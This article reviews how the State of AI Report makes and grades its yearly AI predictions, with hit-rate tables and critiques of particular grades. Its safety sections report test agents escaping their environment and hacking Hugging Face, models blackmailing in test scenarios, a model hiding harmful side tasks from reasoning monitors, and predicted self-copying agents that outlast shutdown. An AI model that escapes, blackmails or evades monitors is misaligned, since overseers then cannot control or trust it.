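# The State of AI Report's annual predictions and how it grades them

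## How does the report make and grade its predictions, and how often is it right?

The State of AI Report is a free slide deck on artificial intelligence that the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every year through his venture capital firm, Air Street Capital. Each edition surveys recent research, business, politics and safety work, and closes with six to ten predictions for the next twelve months. Benaich grades them a year later. The report has made predictions since its first edition in 2018, for a total of 78 by October 2026. Nine are still open. Of the other 69 predictions, 33 came true, 13 came true only in part, and 23 did not come true within the year.

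### The report and its authors

Benaich recalls in a five-year retrospective for Air Street Press, the firm's newsletter, that he started the report with Ian Hogarth, a fellow investor. The two wrote every edition from 2018 to 2022. In 2023 Hogarth left to lead the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government had set up to study the risks of advanced AI. Benaich has since been the sole author, with support from a small team. In his launch letter in Air Street Press (2023), he thanks Othmane Sebbouh, Corina Gurau and Alex Chalmers. The deck has doubled in size, from 156 pages in the first edition to 313 in the 2025 edition, according to the index page of Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*.

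Both founders of the report had money in AI and disclosed it. The last pages of the State of AI Report (2018) list ten startups and eight public companies, including Nvidia and Alphabet, in which one or both founders had an interest as investor or adviser. Benaich, who writes and grades the predictions, still invests in AI companies and mentions several of his holdings in the 2026 edition.

### How a prediction gets its grade

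Benaich now publishes the deck each October, with a set of predictions at the end. The next year's deck grades each prediction and gives a one-line reason. The predictions, grades and reasons also go onto the scorecard, a public web page that covers every edition since 2018 and lets visitors vote on the predictions still open. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, a companion page about the successes, explains why the report does this: "Anyone can narrate what just happened in AI", but committing to a forecast with a date on it is harder.

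The State of AI Report grades each prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss. A hit came true, and a miss did not come true within the year. The report's accuracy page defines a partial as a prediction that had the right direction but failed on a specific condition. For example, the event may have happened at a different scale than predicted, a different company may have brought it about, or a figure may have come close to its threshold without crossing it.

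The accuracy page also states that every prediction should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, so that people can check it within about a year. The team promises never to edit the wording after publication and never to revise a verdict quietly. It grades its own predictions and acknowledges that this is a weakness. It advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion" and to use the published reasons if they want to dispute a grade.

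Some predictions follow the rule about events and thresholds much more closely than others. One of the eight in the 2018 deck was that Chinese and American takeovers of European machine-learning companies would total more than $5 billion, which anyone with a list of deals could check. Another was that a Chinese lab would make "a significant research breakthrough", which leaves the grader to decide what is significant. The newest set, the nine predictions for 2027 in *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), is similarly mixed. One is that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without any upgrade to the underlying model. Another is that American labs will launch "frontier cyberdefense products", a description that many products might fit.

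Some predictions also join two claims in one sentence. One example in *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) is a prediction about shopping by AI agents, which set one figure for a retailer's sales and another for advertising spending. Benaich keeps both parts on record so that the grade tests the actual claim and not just its theme. A double prediction is harder to get fully right, but it can easily earn a partial grade because one half can come true without the other.

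### The results by year

The table below shows the results for each set of predictions. Each set is labeled with the year it was published, so the grades for the 2025 set date from October 2026. The strict hit rate counts only full hits, while the half-credit rate also counts each partial as half a hit.

| Set | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
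| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| All | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The predictions earned 33 hits in 69 grades, a rate of 47.8%. Counting each of the 13 partials as half a hit raises the total to 39.5 and the rate to 57.2%.

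The success rate therefore varies by nine percentage points depending on how partials are counted, and the report's own web pages have not counted them consistently. In July 2026, before the 2025 predictions were graded, the record stood at 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses. The strict rate was 53% (31 out of 59), and half credit for partials raised it to 59% (35 out of 59). But the State of AI Report's scorecard gave 66%, counting every partial as a full hit (39 out of 59), and labelled this figure "with partial credit". *State of AI Report*, a reference text by Benaich on the same website, used the same label for the 59% figure.

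Benaich has tended to use the strict count when he announces a new edition. In his 2023 letter, he scored the 2022 set "5/9" and left its one partial out of the score. In 2025, the 2024 set got 5 out of 10. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called that result "tough but fair".

Sixty-nine predictions are also a small sample. If every prediction had the same chance of success, and each succeeded or failed independently of the others, 33 hits would be compatible with an underlying success rate from about 36% to 59% (the 95% interval from Wilson's standard formula for proportions). The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because predictions about one industry in one year tend to succeed or fail together.

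The range for a single year is so wide that comparisons between years mean little. Five hits out of ten are compatible with any hit rate from 24% to 76%. A forecaster whose predictions each had an even chance of coming true would get at least four hits out of six, the strict result for 2019, about one time in three. The same forecaster would get two or fewer hits out of ten, the result for 2025, about one time in 18, so one result that poor among eight sets of predictions is not very surprising. The table gives no good reason to think that Benaich has become better or worse at predicting since 2018.

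The 2019 predictions scored best, but they had about 15 months to come true, while the 2018 set had twelve. Benaich and Hogarth published the 2019 edition on 28 June 2019, then moved the next one to the autumn and released it on 1 October 2020. The extra three months made any prediction that something would happen more likely to come true. If just one of the 2019 hits came in those months, regrading it as a miss would lower the year's half-credit rate from 75% to 58%, below the rates for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

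### The results by topic, and the misses

The accuracy page also sorts the predictions from 2018 to 2024 by topic, with half credit for partials.

| Topic | Hits | Partials | Misses | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Policy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Biology | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Safety | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Media | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Research | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% |
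| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Investment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

These counts add up to 57, although 59 predictions had grades at the time. One hit and one miss are absent from the breakdown.

The team concludes from these figures that it is better at predicting what the technology and its builders will do than what dealmakers and governments will do within twelve months. The claim about dealmakers has some support, since the page lists a wave of chip-company mergers that never closed, other acquisitions that remained rumours, and a market value for ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, that took years longer to approach than predicted. The claim about governments is weaker because it rests on four predictions under "geopolitics", while the six under "policy", which are also largely about governments, scored 67%. Together, the two topics scored 55%,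 close to the 59% for the whole record at that point.

Each topic has so few predictions that one grade can noticeably change its hit rate. If one geopolitical miss had been a hit, that topic would have a hit rate of 63%, level with research. Pooling topics helps a little. Industry and research together had 16 hits in 26 predictions, against 5 in 16 for hardware, geopolitics and investment. That gap of about 30 points is roughly two standard errors, which would normally be borderline evidence of a real difference. But the weakest topics were chosen for this comparison after the results were in, which makes any gap look like stronger evidence than it is.

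According to the accuracy page, the misses were wrong about "timing, more than direction". For example, Benaich predicted in 2023 that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model. The prediction was a miss in 2024 but came true later. The page's other example is older and comes from the first set of predictions.

In 2018, Benaich and Hogarth expected the trade dispute between the United States and China to draw in America's allies, and predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become "an explicit part of the trade war" within twelve months. The American committee that screens foreign investments had blocked two semiconductor acquisitions within a year, and the 2018 deck put China's annual semiconductor imports at $260 billion. The prediction did not come true in time, and they graded it a miss in 2019. By 2022, however, chips were at the centre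 of American export controls, and Benaich wrote in his retrospective that "it took us a few years to be proven right".

The prediction shows that he and Hogarth understood early where the conflict was heading. But it would have been of little use to somebody planning for the year ending in June 2019, and the grade correctly reflects that. The accuracy page acknowledges that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast."

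Bad timing doesn't explain all the misses, though. The accuracy page gives examples of predictions that came true late but doesn't count them, and some misses still haven't come true. In his retrospective, Benaich concedes that he and his colleagues "repeatedly predicted the demise" of AI chip startups, and that the consolidation they had expected between 2021 and 2023 still hadn't happened. Other predictions got the direction wrong. In 2024 Benaich predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but it grew from $1.4 billion to $3 billion, according to the LessWrong commentary. The accuracy page calls this the worst recent miss and attributes it to underestimating how much a good story attracts investors. It says the prediction that Apple's research would speed up the spread of AI on personal devices was right about the trend but named the wrong company.

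Another problem with excusing missed predictions as early is that almost any prediction that something will happen looks better the longer one waits, because the event can still occur. A fixed one-year period removes that advantage.

### The 2025 set

Benaich published the most recently graded set on 9 October 2025 and reported two hits, five partials and three misses in the edition of 8 October 2026. Its score depends more on partials than that of any other graded set. The table paraphrases all ten predictions from the list reproduced in the LessWrong commentary.

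| Subject | Prediction for the year to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shopping | A big retailer gets over 5% of its online sales through AI agents, and advertising spending connected with such agents reaches $5 billion |
| Open models | A major lab goes back to releasing its frontier models openly, to please the US administration |
| Science | AI agents carry a meaningful discovery all the way from hypothesis to paper |
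| Security | An attack using deepfakes or AI agents leads to the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN |
| Games | A game that AI generates in real time draws the year's largest audience on Twitch, the video-streaming site |
| Diplomacy | "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign-policy doctrine as some countries go without AI of their own |
| Film | A film made with substantial use of AI wins over audiences and provokes a backlash |
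| China | A Chinese lab passes the American ones on a major leaderboard |
| Data centres | Local opposition sweeps the United States and sways some of the 2026 elections |
| State laws | President Trump issues an unconstitutional order banning AI legislation by the states |

The two hits were the predictions about open models and the Chinese lab. The prediction about data centres was a partial because of timing. *The Calls We Got Right* records that opposition to data centres had become a major campaign issue by October 2026, but part of the prediction was about voting in the midterm elections, which were not due until November, after the new edition had come out. That fits poorly with the rule that people should be able to check each prediction within about a year. Of the remaining seven predictions, four were partials and three were misses.

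The 2025 set had three misses, the same number as the sets of 2022, 2023 and 2024, but a larger share of its other predictions were only partly right. Counting only full hits, its success rate was 20%, by far the lowest of any year. Half credit for partials raises the rate to 45%, just ahead of 2018, and full credit raises it to 70%, the same as 2023 and 2024. Adding the 2025 set to the cumulative record lowered the rate of full hits from 53% to 48% and the half-credit rate from 59% to 57%. The full-credit rate, which the scorecard displayed in July, would have risen from 66% to 67%.

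## What has the report predicted about AI safety and policy?

Safety has always been a small part of the predictions. The scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), labels seven of the 78 predictions "safety". Three of those date from October 2026, and the other four come from the 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2025 sets. The report had no safety section until *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) added one. Benaich later attributed the late start, in Air Street Press, to an industry that was "by and large uninterested in these questions". He also wrote that safety took over the debate in 2023, but neither the 2023 nor the 2024 set has a prediction labelled "safety".

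Adding the "policy" and "geopolitics" labels gives a larger group.

| Label | Hits | Partials | Misses | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Policy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Geopolitics | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The 18 graded predictions have a strict hit rate of 39%, or 56% with half credit for partials, compared with 48% and 57% for the whole record. A third of the 18 got partials, compared with about one in seven of the other 51 predictions, and all six partials are from the 2023 and later sets. This is probably partly because many of these predictions name both an event and its cause, and events often happen for other reasons. Benaich has not always graded such cases the same way.

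The policy label also covers topics other than the dangers of AI. Two of its three correct predictions were about business. One was that competition regulators would look into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and the other was that AI labs would change how they obtained training data after lawsuits.

### Secrecy and company governance

In 2018 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that a major research institution would "go dark", keeping key work private "due to geopolitical concerns". They graded this a hit, citing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit that worked on the theory of making advanced AI safe, and OpenAI, for its handling of an early language model called GPT-2.

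MIRI and OpenAI did both hold work back. MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most new results private by default. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and a small version of the model, but it did not release the full version until that November. Neither gave the predicted reason, rivalry between states, so a partial grade would have fitted better. MIRI feared that its results might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, and it wanted its researchers to think without worrying about what was safe to publish. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam.

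In 2019, the State of AI Report predicted that AI governance would become a bigger topic and that at least one major AI company would make "a substantial change to their governance model". The report later graded this a miss, with the comment "Nope, business as usual." OpenAI had set up a capped-profit company in March 2019, but that was three months before the prediction came out, too early to count. OpenAI's next upheavals came in November 2023, when its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days, and in October 2025, when the company turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation.

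### Money for alignment

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In 2022 Benaich and Hogarth predicted that more than $100 million would go into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" within a year, as more people became aware of the risk of letting capabilities advance faster than safety. Benaich graded the prediction a hit because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised up to $4 billion in September 2023. The State of AI Report team's page of successful predictions instead cites the $450 million Anthropic raised in May 2023. Both sums are far above the threshold, so the grade depends on whether Anthropic counts as a dedicated alignment organisation.

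There is a case for counting Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety company, employs many alignment researchers, and said that the May round would support further safety research. But it also builds and sells some of the most capable models in the world, so it is hard to call it "dedicated". Benaich and Hogarth had themselves seen it as a contender in AI capabilities, predicting in 2021 that it would publish work good enough to become "a third pole of AGI research", where AGI means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The September money came from Amazon as part of a deal that made Anthropic a major customer for Amazon's cloud computing and chips, so it is weak evidence that investors had become aware of the risk.

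Anthropic had also raised $580 million in April 2022, six months before the prediction. If Anthropic counts, that round alone was almost six times the threshold, and the prediction was for much less than had just been raised. If it doesn't, most of the money would have to go to nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which had been receiving far smaller grants. The prediction would then have been bold, and there is no evidence in the published reason that it came true.

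Hogarth was an investor in Anthropic. He had left the report for his government post before Benaich graded the prediction, so his investment is more of a reason to scrutinize the prediction's wording than its grade.

### Regulation at home and abroad

Benaich and Hogarth also predicted in 2022 that an elected politician in Britain, the United States or the European Union would back "a proposal to regulate AGI Labs like Biosafety Labs". Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work under four biosafety levels, with stricter containment at each level, and the proposal would treat the most advanced AI in a similar way. Benaich graded this a miss, noting that calls for regulation had grown but nobody in office had backed the biosafety approach.

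That was a strict grade. In September 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a licence from an independent oversight body. In the same month Anthropic published a safety policy with levels loosely modelled on biosafety levels. No politician had clearly backed both licensing and the comparison with biosafety, but a grader as generous as the one who passed the 2018 secrecy prediction could have called this a partial.

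For the following year, Benaich predicted "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments", in effect that things would stay as they were. He graded it a hit because the promises that governments and companies made at summits in Bletchley, England, in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024 were voluntary. In explaining the grade, he left out the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a legally binding treaty that the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024. "Limited progress" is still a fair description, because the treaty binds only the countries that ratify it and lets each of them decide how to apply it to private companies.

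The obstacles remained two years later. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that when the UN Security Council discussed frontier AI in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on the subject "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

In 2024, Benaich predicted that early implementation of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, would be "softer than anticipated after lawmakers worry they've overreached". A year later he graded this partly correct because the European Commission was phasing in obligations and relying on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Neither shows that anyone softened the law after the prediction, since the Act already contained a phased timetable and provided for codes of practice when it came into force in August 2024,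 two months earlier.

Much better evidence came in July 2026, when an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The first of those duties had been due in August 2026. Benaich had exactly this kind of delay in mind, but it came nine months after he graded the prediction, so it supports his reading of European politics without changing the grade.

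### Two predictions with criteria published in advance

Before grading its 2025 predictions, the team published essays explaining what would count as success for two of them. It graded both as partial, but by the essays' standards, both look like misses.

One of them was that President Trump would issue an executive order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order in December 2025. In State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, the team set out three outcomes:

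- A Supreme Court ruling against the order, or against its key applications, would be a clean hit.
- Injunctions from lower courts alone "would argue for a partial".
- If the government's lawsuits succeeded, or never reached the Supreme Court in time, "the miss is ours".

The team says it graded the prediction as partial because the order targeted state laws through lawsuits and funding pressure, and because it had found no matching Supreme Court decision. Its explanation doesn't mention a lower-court injunction.

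The best-known case doesn't supply one either. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A magistrate judge then suspended enforcement of the law until the court could rule on xAI's planned request to block it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked to suspend deadlines in the case because state legislators might rewrite the law. The judge paused the state law and made no finding about Trump's order. The case's link to the order is also uncertain. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement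 did not mention the task force Trump had created to bring such suits.

Even the first half of the prediction came true only loosely, because the order told the Justice Department to sue and agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states, but did not ban anything. Bateman, Leicht and colleagues (2025) stressed in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* that the order's effects would depend on court cases that could take years. By June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

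The team had replaced the report's general rules with specific ones, and under those the prediction was a miss, unless a lower court blocked Trump's order and the scorecard left that out. The partial grade makes sense under the general rules, because Trump issued the order and the prediction got the direction right.

The other prediction was that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger "the first NATO/UN emergency debate on AI security". State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* requires an urgent session of the Security Council, or formal consultations among NATO members, in response to a specific attack. A scheduled debate on the general theme "does not clear the bar". Only the emergency would have been new, because the Council had already held scheduled debates on AI. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists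 a British-led meeting in July 2023 and an American-led one in December 2024, and South Korea was planning another for September 2025, just before Benaich published the prediction.

An attack did happen in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Security Council met on 23 September to discuss the risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the members that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also spoke.

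The attack was part of the background to the meeting, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as the Council's first devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. But France called the meeting as that month's Council president, much as Britain and the United States had called theirs. It took place during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, under the general theme "Artificial Intelligence and International Security", according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). In his published reason, Benaich concedes that nobody had established that an attack triggered an emergency debate.

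This partial grade is easier to defend than the one for Trump's order, because the attack and the discussion both took place and the essay defined a hit without saying what would earn a partial. Still, the team had described incidents that lead to briefings but not an emergency session as "the nearest misses". Grading both predictions as misses would lower the 2025 set's half-credit rate from 45% to 35%.

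### The safety predictions for 2027

Three safety predictions are open until the next edition, and all three are about security or control of AI agents.

The most alarming prediction is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal "the complete weights of a closed frontier model" from a leading lab. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has all of them and enough computing power can run the model. To settle the prediction, the lab or a government would have to confirm that the full set had been stolen, and investigators would have to show that AI carried out most of the attack. Stolen research ideas would not count. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* treats theft of weights and theft of algorithmic secrets as separate problems that call for separate defences.

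"AI-led" needs a threshold. One possible guide is the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers had Claude carry out 80 to 90% of the operation. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can do the technical part. The agents used at least three previously unknown security flaws, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Benaich reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private repositories. A lab's most valuable weights should be better protected than those systems. A lab also might not notice a theft, or might not announce it, and the prediction would then be graded a miss even though it had come true.

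Another prediction is that a deployed agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after its original instance "is shut down". Computer logs could settle this if they showed the copying, the shutdown and the copy still running. "Deployed" presumably rules out agents in tests, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. It is harder to say what counts as an agent copying itself, because an agent is a model plus the software, instructions and stored notes that direct it. Copying the weights of a large closed model would be a serious breach, but it is far easier to copy only the software and notes to a rented server and call the same model from there over the internet. The wording also doesn't require the copying to be unauthorised, so the prediction could come true if an engineer told an agent to move to a new server and then switched off the old one. Benaich would need to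 exclude that case for a correct prediction to be much evidence about safety.

The third prediction is that American labs will "officially launch frontier cyberdefense products" to help others counter threats from frontier AI. Benaich wrote of it, "I don't see any other way around this." Two product announcements would be enough to fulfil it, and it was nearly true when he published it. OpenAI had introduced Aardvark, an agent that finds security flaws in software, in October 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic had started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a powerful unreleased model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Both began with restricted access, so a strict grader could say that neither was an official product launch.

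A better test, given his reason for making the prediction, would be whether victims of such an attack can use a leading American model to investigate it. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained attack commands, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights. A product launch might not solve that problem.

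### Subjects without a prediction

The seven safety predictions cover secrecy, company governance, funding, diplomacy, theft, escape and products. None is about whether alignment methods work. The one about self-copying agents comes closest, since it concerns what a model does, but a single escape would be little evidence of how well any particular training method works.

The 2026 edition has plenty of material for such predictions. Benaich reports that Anthropic trained models on documents explaining the company's principles and on stories illustrating them. The rate of blackmail in fictional test scenarios fell from 65% to 19%, but he notes that nobody has yet established whether such gains hold up in real use. He also reports that, in tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at hiding harmful side tasks from monitors that could read only its written reasoning, though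 monitors that could also see its actions caught nearly all of the tasks.

Both results come with numbers, so predictions about them could have numerical thresholds. Benaich could have predicted the next generation of models' blackmail rate on the same test, or the share of sabotage that a monitor would catch. He could also have made a prediction about the debate over slowing AI development. He asks who could order labs to stop, when they could resume work and how anyone would verify compliance, but none of his nine predictions for 2027 is about a pause.

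## Would an outside grader give the same grades?

An outside grader who held every prediction to its original wording would change about fourteen of the 69 grades. Some changes would raise the score, but more would lower it, and the strict hit rate would fall from 48% to about 42%. In many of these cases, the published reason for the grade is enough to show that the grade doesn't fit the prediction's wording.

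### A hit that failed both of its conditions

The clearest case is Benaich and Hogarth's 2021 prediction that small hybrid vision models would match the best accuracy on ImageNet with ten times fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare vision models. The best model at the time, Google's CoAtNet-7, had 2.44 billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 90.88%, meaning that its first guess was right for that share of the photographs. It combined a transformer, the basis of today's language models, with the older convolutional network.

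A hit therefore needed a model with at least 90.88% accuracy and at most 244 million parameters. The State of AI Report scorecard explains its grade by saying that Google's MaxViT, with 475 million parameters, "almost matched" CoAtNet-7 by scoring 89.53%. MaxViT was about a fifth the size of CoAtNet-7, but nearly twice the permitted size. Its accuracy was also 1.35 percentage points too low, so it made about 15% more mistakes than CoAtNet-7.

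"Match" might allow a small shortfall in accuracy, but "ten times fewer" can't mean five. MaxViT was still progress in the direction Benaich and Hogarth had predicted. Under the State of AI Report's own rules, a prediction earns a partial when a result approaches its threshold without crossing it.

### Other generous hits

In 2021, Benaich and Hogarth also predicted that AI agents trained with transformer world models would "surpass human performance in large and rich game environments". A world model is a network that learns how an environment responds to actions, so that an agent can practise in simulation. They graded the prediction a hit because two systems, DeepMind's Gato and the University of Geneva's IRIS, "make progress in this direction", but progress is a reason for a partial. Gato had no world model and learned mainly by imitating recorded examples. IRIS had one and beat the human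 reference score on 10 of 26 Atari games, but these are simple console games from decades ago.

One 2022 prediction was that a leading language model would train on ten times more data than DeepMind's Chinchilla, proving the value of adding data over adding parameters. Chinchilla had used 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the threshold was 14 trillion. Benaich graded the prediction a hit because GPT-4 had reportedly used 13 trillion, or 9.3 times as many. He introduced this evidence in the 2023 deck with "We don't know for sure", but the scorecard omits that caveat. The same deck quotes OpenAI's statement that it would not disclose GPT-4's size or how it built the dataset. Nobody outside the company could therefore tell how much of the model's success came from data and how much from size, so the prediction deserved a partial at most.

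Two hits relied on events that happened before the prediction. In October 2023, Benaich predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, or Spotify's Top Hits 2024. A year later Benaich wrote that this "had already happened last year" with "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd. It came out in April 2023, streaming services removed it within weeks, and it never reached the Billboard top ten. It was also too early to fulfil a prediction made in October about the following year. The other evidence was a song that reached number 27 in Germany in the right period, so a partial grade is reasonable.

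The second case is the 2024 prediction that somebody with no coding ability would single-handedly make an app or website that went viral. Benaich's evidence was Formula Bot, a site that turns plain English into spreadsheet formulas, which drew 100,000 visitors overnight in 2022, two years before the prediction. Tools that write software from a description spread quickly in 2025, so a better example may well exist. The scorecard doesn't include one, so the prediction is a miss on the published evidence.

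Three more hits are borderline:

- **The first 10-trillion-parameter model (2020).** The scorecard cites Microsoft's demonstration of training at up to 32 trillion parameters. That was a test of whether its software could handle such a size, and it did not produce a finished model. Alibaba researchers did describe a trained 10-trillion-parameter model, M6-10T, on 8 October 2021. This was a week after the twelve months ended but four days before the grade came out, so a lenient grader could keep the hit for a different reason.
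- **Audio tools with 100,000 developers (2022).** The evidence is that two companies, ElevenLabs and Resemble.ai, each claimed over a million users. Most users of a voice generator are not developers, though one in ten would have been enough.
- **A major lab returning to open models to please the US administration (2025).** The scorecard cites releases by Poolside and Nvidia and a commitment by Reflection. In the 2026 edition, however, Benaich describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, none of which made the cited releases. The reason also doesn't establish why the companies acted.

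A grade can be right even when the evidence given for it is weak. Benaich and Hogarth predicted in 2021 that DeepMind would make a major breakthrough in the physical sciences. They graded this a hit and cited three papers "in mathematics and material science", though mathematics is not a physical science. Better evidence for the same grade is a system that DeepMind and Swiss physicists published in February 2022, which controlled the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor.

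### The chip prediction and its changed wording

The most serious problem with any single grade is that Benaich changed the prediction before grading it. In the 2023 deck, he predicted that a large AI company such as OpenAI "acquires an inference-focused AI chip company" (inference is running a model after training). In the 2024 deck, he changed the wording to "acquires or builds" and graded the prediction a hit. He reasoned that OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly raising huge sums to do this, and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were still developing their own chips.

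None of that is an acquisition, so the original prediction was a miss. The evidence barely supports the new wording either. Reports that Altman was raising money don't show that he had built a company, and the other four were designing chips inside their existing businesses. If in-house chips count, the reworded prediction was true before Benaich made it, because Google had run its first inference chips since 2015.

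Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money, has an independent copy of the original sentence. The market *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip* was to pay out according to the 2024 report's verdict. Under that rule, someone who correctly bet that no such acquisition would happen would lose.

The team kept its promise never to edit a prediction's wording in the 2023 deck, which still has the original sentence. But the scorecard lists the broader version as the prediction, with a note that the 2024 deck "broadened" it. A careful reader can see the change from the note, but it doesn't explain why the grade should depend on the new text. The web introduction to *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024) warns against "replacing a specific prediction with a broader claim that is easier to satisfy". The equivalent page for *State of AI Report 2023*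 (Benaich, 2023) warns against "rounding a nearby event into a complete success".

### Grades that were too harsh

Benaich has also been too strict at times. In 2022, he and Hogarth predicted that Nvidia would announce "a strategic relationship with an AGI focused organisation". Benaich graded this a partial because Nvidia had invested in several such organisations, including Cohere, Inflection and Adept, "rather than one". The prediction required only one relationship, so this looks like a hit.

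A 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate, without major alternatives, also got a partial grade. The published reason begins with "Yes", followed by a comment that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". The prediction was vague, but hardly anyone would dispute that deep learning dominated AI in the following year.

In 2023 Benaich predicted that the market for technology listings would recover and that at least one AI-focused company would have a major listing. He graded the prediction a partial because the chip company Cerebras had filed to go public. He didn't mention two companies that had listed on Nasdaq within the year: Astera Labs, which makes chips that connect AI processors, in March 2024, and the medical-data company Tempus AI in June. Both were worth billions of dollars but were much smaller than Databricks, the example in the prediction. Whether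 their listings were major is debatable, but a hit seems the better grade.

The most harshly graded miss was Benaich's prediction that financial institutions would launch "GPU debt funds", which would lend money for AI chips so that startups didn't have to sell shares to pay for them. In 2024 Benaich wrote that "we're yet to see anyone go down the debt route." But CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips in August 2023, and it borrowed another $7.5 billion in May 2024. Its competitor Lambda took a $500 million loan of the same kind in April 2024. The first loan came before the prediction, and a loan is not a dedicated fund, so the prediction didn't fully come true, but it deserves a partial.

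At least one outside reader has also found Benaich strict. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, thought the team could have claimed seven or eight hits out of ten for its 2024 predictions instead of five, according to *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*. Counting both partials as hits would give seven.

### Deadlines after the grading date

Benaich publishes his grades in early October, but American elections take place in November. Twice he has had to grade a prediction about an election before the vote.

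The first of these predictions was that a generative AI media company would be under investigation for misuse of its product in the 2024 US election. Benaich graded it a partial on 10 October 2024, 26 days before the vote, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." A partial is for a prediction that came true in part, but he cited no investigation. The nearest event was the automated phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice in January 2024. The authorities pursued the political consultant behind the calls and a telecoms company that carried them, rather than the maker of the voice-cloning tool. Benaich should have left the prediction open in October, and without evidence of an investigation it should now be graded a miss.

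The second was the 2025 prediction, graded a partial, that opposition to data centres would take the United States "by storm" and sway some of the 2026 elections. Good evidence supports the first half. Benaich cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear plant. He also cites a count of at least 45 projects, worth nearly $68 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter. Critics of data centres had also won primaries.

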